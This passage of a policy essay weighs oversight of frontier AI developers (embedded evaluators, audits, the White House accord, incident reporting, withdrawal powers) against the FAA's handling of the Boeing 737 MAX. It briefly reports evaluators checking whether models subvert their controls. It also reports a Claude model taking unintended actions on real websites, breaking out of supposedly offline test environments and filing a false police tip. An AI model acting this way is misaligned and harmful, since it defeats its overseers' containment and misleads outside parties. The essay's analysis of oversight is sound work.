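In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access there too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results), including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks makes its role look like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months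 examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would be able to tell.

Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says plainly that this arrangement differs from what Altman promised, and that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

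Critics focused on assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

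The Slack restriction is serious because an assessor who sees only test results and prepared documentation could miss warnings like those about MCAS. Much of what the public knows about MCAS comes from internal emails and instant messages, including the 2015 question about a single sensor and the test pilot's 2016 trouble with trim. Neither appeared in the formal safety documents.

By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the AI safety pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If Apollo reports that it found no evidence of subversion, readers will need to know how much of the evidence it could examine.

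### Who can redact or delay a report

The published terms differ in ways that affect how much a reader can learn:

| Assessment | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo also can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected the conclusions |
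| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. The same reasoning applies to a request that defeats a model's safeguards. The case for delay is much weaker when assessors find that a company's tests are inadequate, because attackers can't use that finding. A fixed limit on the delay would stop a company from postponing an embarrassing report until after a launch.

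The restriction on internal models conflicts with one reason for embedding assessors, since some of the most serious risks may arise before release. Transluce's agreement partly makes up for this. The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will get the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

The right to describe a redaction is the most valuable term in these agreements. A blacked-out passage shows readers that something is missing, but if the passage were removed silently, the report would look complete. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR similarly stated that it knew of no important redactions except those it had noted.

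### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

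It originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

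The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as the White House put it (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The break-ins of 2026 fit that description well.

The companies have to hire auditors before the standards exist. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but cannot judge whether its controls are adequate until there are standards to judge them against. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline without a completed audit.

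Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. For now, no company risks losing permission to release a model for missing a deadline.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

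OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

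Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting information about unreleased models, and a person can raise valid safety concerns and still break a confidentiality rule. A company could also use such a rule as a pretext. To decide, an investigator would need to see the messages, the policy in force when the researchers sent them, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things.

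The case does show that internal assessors depend on the company for their jobs and their access to the model, and that OpenAI investigated and decided the matter itself. It also shows that at least one researcher and the company disagreed about how staff should talk to an outside evaluator. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, that disagreement could leave other employees unsure which conversations with METR are acceptable, and some may avoid talking to METR at all.

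One dispute doesn't show how common pressure is. Boeing's 2016 survey had weaknesses, but it collected answers to the same questions from many representatives. OpenAI could have an outside body survey its safety staff anonymously about whether they have felt pressure to approve a result and whether they would feel free to talk to an embedded assessor.

### The argument for independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for replacing self-assessment, drawing on the 737 MAX among other cases. It argues that the public can't check an AI company's safety claims, because some of the necessary information is rightly kept secret from attackers and competitors, and much of the rest takes expertise to interpret. It also argues that other industries give little reason to trust companies that are "checking their own homework". The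 paper therefore proposes that independent experts see the secret information and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do.

The auditors would check whether a company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would examine the whole company and not just its models, since a danger can come from weak security or from the way managers make decisions. The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they can give:

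| AI Assurance Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and a starting point for all developers of advanced models |
| AAL-2 | More access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers. |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. |

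METR's work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, since it included interviews and extensive internal data, but it covered one subject, not the whole company. Transluce's six weeks of work at OpenAI looks closer to AAL-1.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audits should expire fits MCAS best. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. Under this rule, Boeing's 2016 redesign would have ended the earlier safety finding, but only if the auditor had heard about it. Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for continuous monitoring and new reviews after major changes.

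### Objections to auditing

Developers know their models better than outsiders do because they have the training data, the computing power and the staff who watched the model develop. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers for similar reasons. METR's experience partly answers the objection that outsiders know too little to assess a model. With half a person-year of work, outsiders reached a different judgment from Anthropic on whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. But they used Anthropic's data, and an error in it would have misled both. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that access isn't enough unless evaluators also have expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports.

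A harder problem is that the standards for auditing AI are immature. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that accountants have debated for decades, but there is no agreement on how much evidence is enough to show that an AI model won't deceive its developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". This is a good reason not to let an auditor certify a model as safe, but audits need not wait for better standards, because many useful checks need no theory of AI safety. An auditor can find out whether the company tested the version it released, whether the monitors were switched on and whether a test environment that was supposed to be offline really was.

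Auditors can also come to serve the companies they audit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would generally have to withdraw. He also rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

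METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, although the companies supply computing resources. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but both organizations still depend on the companies for access. Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it hopes to carry out a larger assessment there in early 2027 and the details are not yet settled. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it has not already been captured, but the disagreement was mild, since both agreed that the risk was low.

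There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays an auditor changes what the auditor reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

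Choosing auditors at random would be difficult for AI, because judging a model is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney and few organizations have the skills to do it. The central fund and the rechecking would be easier to adopt. Brundage and colleagues propose rules against shopping for a favorable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to oversee the auditors. That body would be modeled on the one Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage's coauthors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits but would also be subject to the new body.

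A developer's own staff are less independent than any of these evaluators, so these objections don't favor self-assessment. They do mean that an outside auditor's name on a report is not enough reason to trust it.

### Questions for a safety report written by the developer

A customer, official or journalist can ask the following about a system card or risk report without any access to the model:

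1. Did the company test the version it is selling? If it changed the model, its tools or its permissions afterward, which tests did it repeat?
2. Who chose the thresholds, and has the company changed them since it saw the results?
3. How close was each result to the threshold, and how uncertain was it? "Below the limit" could mean half the limit or 99% of it.
4. What happened when the company used the model internally before release?
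5. Which safeguards does the conclusion depend on, and how often did each one fail in testing? If people are one of the safeguards, how many harmful actions did they catch?
6. Did anyone inside the company disagree with the conclusion, and who decided against them?
7. Who had the power to stop the release, and do they report to someone who wanted it to go ahead?
8. Is there a longer private version? If so, who outside the company has read it, and do they think the public version gives a fair impression?
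9. Who selected and paid the outside evaluators? What did they ask to see and not get, and who could redact or delay their findings?
10. What change to the model or its use would make the report out of date, and who would notice?

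## Responding to the first failure

Boeing and the FAA certified the 737 MAX on the assumption that pilots would stop a false MCAS activation. The Lion Air crash on October 29, 2018, was strong evidence against that assumption. When an accident contradicts a safety assessment, a certifier has to work out which assumption failed and estimate the remaining risk without relying on it. The certifier can then judge whether the product is safe enough to use until the manufacturer fixes it.

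The FAA let the aircraft keep flying during the 132 days between the two crashes. It had identified the immediate danger about a week after the first crash, but its estimate of the remaining risk still depended on pilots responding correctly.

### The directive that did not name MCAS

Indonesian investigators said early on that flight 610 had received false AOA data. According to the FAA (2020), the agency made a quick risk assessment on November 5 and decided it had to act urgently. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin the next day. On November 7 the FAA issued a mandatory emergency airworthiness directive that required crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

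Boeing's bulletin contained the most important practical facts, including that the nose-down trim could keep returning until the crew used the cutout switches. But neither the bulletin nor the FAA's directive named MCAS, and the directive did not mention the Lion Air crash.

An early draft of the directive named MCAS, but *The New York Times* reported that an FAA manager had told engineers at the last minute to remove the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA the following August, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. The FAA wanted them to recognize a runaway stabilizer instead of trying to diagnose MCAS. That is a good reason to keep the name out of a checklist, but pilots read a directive on the ground, when they have time to learn how a system works.

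Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after many had asked for information. On November 27, Boeing officials met American Airlines pilots and predicted that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

### Working through the FAA's risk analysis

On December 3, FAA staff estimated how many more crashes MCAS would cause if Boeing did not fix it. They used the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the general formula:

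fleet risk = expected number of failures × chance that a failure leads to an accident × severity

For MCAS, a failure was a false activation, and it led to an accident if the crew did not stop it. The FAA assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. The House Committee reports these inputs and results:

| Input or result | FAA figure |
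|---|---|
| Eventual size of the fleet | 4,800 aircraft |
| Lifetime of the fleet | 30 years |
| Crews that would fail to respond properly, despite the directive | 1 in 100 |
| Fatal crashes without a fix | More than 15 |
| Deaths | More than 2,900 |

If 1 in 100 false activations leads to a crash, 15 crashes over 30 years correspond to 1,500 false activations, or about 50 a year. The FAA therefore expected this failure to happen regularly and relied on pilots to prevent a crash almost every time.

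The FAA's guideline for passenger aircraft calls for corrective action if a fault would cause more than 0.02 fatal accidents over the fleet's remaining life. The MCAS estimate was at least 750 times that limit. Nobody disputed that the aircraft needed a fix. According to a form in the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), Boeing had also classified the problem as a safety issue.

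The short-term risk looked much smaller. Fifteen crashes in 30 years is one every two years for a fleet of 4,800. At the same rate per aircraft, the 387 in service by March 2019 would have had one crash about every 25 years, so a repair that took a few months could seem quick enough.

The estimate depended heavily on how often pilots would fail to handle the fault. If 1 crew in 10 failed instead of 1 in 100, the estimate would rise from 15 crashes to 150. Only two crews were known to have faced the fault by then, both on the same Lion Air aircraft, and one of them had crashed. Later crews had the directive, but nobody had tested how much it would help.

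The FAA could also have compared its estimate with the fleet's record. The 737 MAX had flown about 500,000 hours with one fatal crash. If each aircraft flew 2,000 hours a year, the FAA's analysis implied one crash per 19 million hours. The observed rate was almost 40 times higher.

The FAA has separate guidelines for the risk to an individual passenger while a repair is under way. If the risk exceeds 1 death per million flight hours, airlines should keep passenger flights to a minimum as far as practical. If it exceeds 10 per million, the aircraft should not carry passengers. The observed rate was twice the lower limit and a fifth of the higher one.

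With only one crash, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20 million to 1 in 90,000, and the upper end is just past the limit for carrying passengers. The record was too short to show whether the aircraft was too dangerous to fly. The National Academies criticized the FAA's method because it compares a single best estimate with each limit and ignores the margin of error.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

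An FAA review board considered the analysis on December 11. Dickson said the FAA had used it to decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing told FlightGlobal that the board thought the directive and Boeing's guidance were sufficient until new software was ready, and that Boeing had reached the same conclusion in a separate risk analysis.

Dickson gave Congress another explanation in December 2019, testifying that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. But in later written answers he said the agency had known that a faulty AOA sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down. When the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided that Boeing must change the design.

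Only the FAA's administrator can ground an aircraft, and the agency gives its engineers no numerical threshold for recommending it. The National Academies supported leaving that recommendation to judgment, but stressed that senior officials need to know and understand the results of a serious risk analysis. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told House Committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of this analysis. The FAA would not tell the committee who else had known about it.

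The FAA and Boeing also spent much of this period asking whether Boeing had complied with the rules. In a presentation to the FAA on December 17, Boeing acknowledged the gaps in its failure analysis of MCAS but concluded that none was a violation. The FAA's draft review, dated February 8, also found no violation.

That draft should have worried the FAA anyway. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes the draft's finding that an independent reviewer of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. Whether Boeing had broken a rule mattered for enforcement, but to decide whether passengers should fly the next day, the FAA needed to know whether it could still trust the assessment. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and an employee opened and printed it the day after.

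Meanwhile, the promised repair fell further behind schedule. Boeing had estimated about six weeks, which would have meant early January. By the time of the second crash, Boeing was working toward April 12, according to Insurance Journal, and the FAA's risk analysis allowed until July. A temporary measure that is acceptable for six weeks may be unacceptable for eight months, so a certifier should give it an expiry date and make the manufacturer justify any extension.

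Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, which increased the fleet by more than half and put more people at risk. The FAA could have limited the danger by stopping deliveries, even if it was unwilling to ground the aircraft already in service.

### The order of the groundings

Regulators outside the United States acted before the FAA did:

- **March 10, 2019:** Flight 302 crashed, and Ethiopian Airlines grounded its other 737 MAX aircraft.
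- **March 11:** China became the first country to order a grounding. The FAA told other regulators that it had no data to justify action.
- **March 12:** Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, France, Germany and others followed, and the European Union closed its airspace to the aircraft. That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, said there was "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".
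- **March 13:** Canada grounded it. The United States followed at 3 p.m., after about 50 other regulators had acted.

Two pieces of evidence changed the FAA's mind. Investigators found a part in the wreckage showing that the flaps were up, as they had to be for MCAS to activate. Improved satellite data also showed that the aircraft's path resembled that of Lion Air flight 610. Bahrami said that after seeing this on a call with Boeing, he went straight to Elwell and told him they had to ground the fleet.

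AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that a Transportation Department review found the FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its staff. After the second crash, the FAA should have required evidence that the crashes were different before letting the aircraft fly. It already knew of a fault that could crash this model soon after takeoff, and a second one had just crashed soon after takeoff. Waiting can be reasonable after a single unexplained accident, since a regulator that reacts to every superficial similarity will ground many safe aircraft.

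The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* notes that the FAA later declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the National Academies panel reviewing its risk assessment method. The panel made 13 recommendations without hearing how the agency had used the method in its most important case.

### The redesign

The FAA identified seven problems that Boeing had to address before the 737 MAX could return to service:

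| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| MCAS acted on one AOA vane. | The software compares both vanes and does not activate MCAS if they disagree. |
| MCAS activated again after each use of the pilots' trim switches. | It can activate once, and not again until the AOA has returned to a low value. |
| Each activation moved the stabilizer further, wherever it already was. | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. |
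| Crews could not manage the trim and several alerts together. | Boeing revised eight emergency and fault checklists, and pilots get new training. |
| The AOA disagree alert did not work on most aircraft. | It works on all of them. |
| A very rare computer fault could also run the stabilizer away. | The two flight control computers check each other and shut down a false command. |
| A repair shop and an airline missed a miscalibrated sensor. | Repair shops make an independent final check, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before flying it again. |

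The first change would have prevented MCAS from activating on both accident flights. The new software allows MCAS to activate only if the vanes differ by no more than 5.5 degrees, and on those flights they differed by about 21 and 59 degrees. The next two changes limit the damage if the comparison misses a fault, for example because both vanes freeze at the same wrong angle.

The computer cross-check most clearly reflects a change in what the FAA expected of pilots. After the first crash, the agency had relied on crews to carry out a procedure quickly if the stabilizer system failed. It now required that safety after any foreseeable failure of that system not depend on how quickly the crew acted.

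Training requirements changed just as much. In January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots only read about the revised MCAS, the lowest level of differences training. The FAA warned on March 1 that this might not be enough, but agreed to evaluate the proposal in simulator tests scheduled for March 13, the day it ended up grounding the fleet. The final terms required every 737 MAX pilot to train in a full simulator, including practice with a false AOA reading and a runaway stabilizer.

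The repair took far longer than six weeks, partly because the FAA and Boeing kept finding other problems. In January 2020, the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software, although simulator tests had not shown this fault. In April, Boeing had to correct two more software problems. Some wires to the stabilizer motor were also too close together, and the FAA rejected Boeing's request to leave them as they were.

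More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review. By August 2020 they had spent over 60,000 hours on it, and the agency had kept responsibility for every approval related to the MCAS changes instead of delegating any to Boeing. The FAA lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, after 20 months.

### What Europe and Canada added

With the new software, a faulty vane can still set off the stick shaker and corrupt one pilot's airspeed and altitude readings. European and Canadian regulators wanted more protection against this, so when they cleared the aircraft in January 2021, both required a procedure that the FAA had not. It lets pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker.

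A confused crew that is able to switch off the stall warning might switch off a genuine one. But a crew that has correctly identified a false warning can stop the control column from shaking, which makes it easier to think and talk for the rest of the flight. Canada also set its own training requirements. The European regulator, EASA, temporarily banned autopilot use for certain high-precision landing approaches, and Boeing agreed to develop a third source of AOA information.

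Congress later required both a third source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false warnings. Foreign regulators had identified these improvements, which the FAA's own conditions for returning the aircraft to service left out. This is a good argument for letting more than one authority examine a repair. The aircraft did not return to commercial service in China, the first country to ground it, until January 2023.

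### Who can withdraw an AI model

The European Union has the closest equivalent to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

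The Act gives little guidance on how much evidence the Commission needs. Before asking a developer to add safeguards against a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's own records, and there may be no equivalent of a plane's wreckage or satellite track to examine without the developer's help.

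The United States has no AI regulator with a similar power. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in a 2021 settlement it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But that power is poorly suited to cases where a company describes its model honestly and then discovers that the model is dangerous.

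For now, AI developers mostly decide for themselves how to respond to a failure. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. This resembles a grounding because it stopped a whole type of activity without waiting for a fix for each case. Unlike an airline, Anthropic can also decide for itself when to resume.

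The suspension came ten weeks after Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins during its security tests. Those incidents had already disproved the assumption that the test environments were offline. A developer could apply the lesson of the 737 MAX by listing the assumptions behind each release or test in advance and stopping when an incident disproves one. It would then have to show that restarting was safe, rather than continue until someone else proved the danger.

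### Reporting an incident, and noticing it

California and the European Union both require some AI developers to report serious incidents:

| Rules | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on advanced models | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
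| EU AI Act, with deadlines from its voluntary code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not have qualified under either, because it injured nobody and the police never acted on it. But a false witness statement in a murder case could send detectives after an innocent person, and the developer would want to know about the fault before that happened. Aviation regulators collect reports of faults and near misses for the same reason.

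Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. Even a strict deadline would have applied only to those nine days, because these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. They could also discourage a company from searching its records, since finding something would start the deadline.

A web form that an agent fills in with false information can look like any other, so it is easier to miss than an airliner crash. Regulators could require developers to search their agents' activity regularly and publish how long they take to find incidents. A developer could measure this by planting examples and timing how long its staff or monitors take to notice them. An agent that fills in forms could also identify itself and give a contact address, so the recipient could report a problem immediately.

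Reporting duties are also unclear for models still in testing. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to be a simulation but reached real companies does not clearly fit either category.

### Central updates, released weights and accident investigators

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it centrally, as OpenAI did with its overly flattering ChatGPT update. This makes a temporary withdrawal less disruptive than grounding a fleet, so a developer should need less evidence to justify one. A withdrawal can still disrupt users, particularly a hospital or bank with no replacement ready. A hasty correction can also introduce new faults, as Boeing's software work showed.

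After a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, for anyone to download, it can publish a corrected version, and a regulator can stop it from distributing the old one, but neither can find and delete every copy. Airlines must obey an airworthiness directive wherever their aircraft are, while someone with a downloaded model can ignore any warning. A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore has to assume it will never be able to ground the model.

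AI also has no equivalent of aviation's international system for investigating accidents. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it can take part. The purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The rules gave Indonesia and Ethiopia a right to investigate an American design, with help from US experts who did not work for the FAA or Boeing.

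When an AI agent causes harm, the developer usually investigates its own product and decides what to publish. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, and the people who run them cannot demand a company's records. An official investigator could demand those records and publish any disagreement with the developer, just as the Ethiopian, American and French investigators published their disagreements with one another over flight 302.

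Such investigations are slow, and Indonesia's final report on Lion Air flight 610 came out a year after the crash, too late to prevent the second crash. But its investigators had shared their finding of false angle-of-attack data within eight days, early enough for Boeing and the FAA to warn every airline that flew the 737 MAX. Investigators of AI failures would need the same freedom to release urgent facts before finishing a report.
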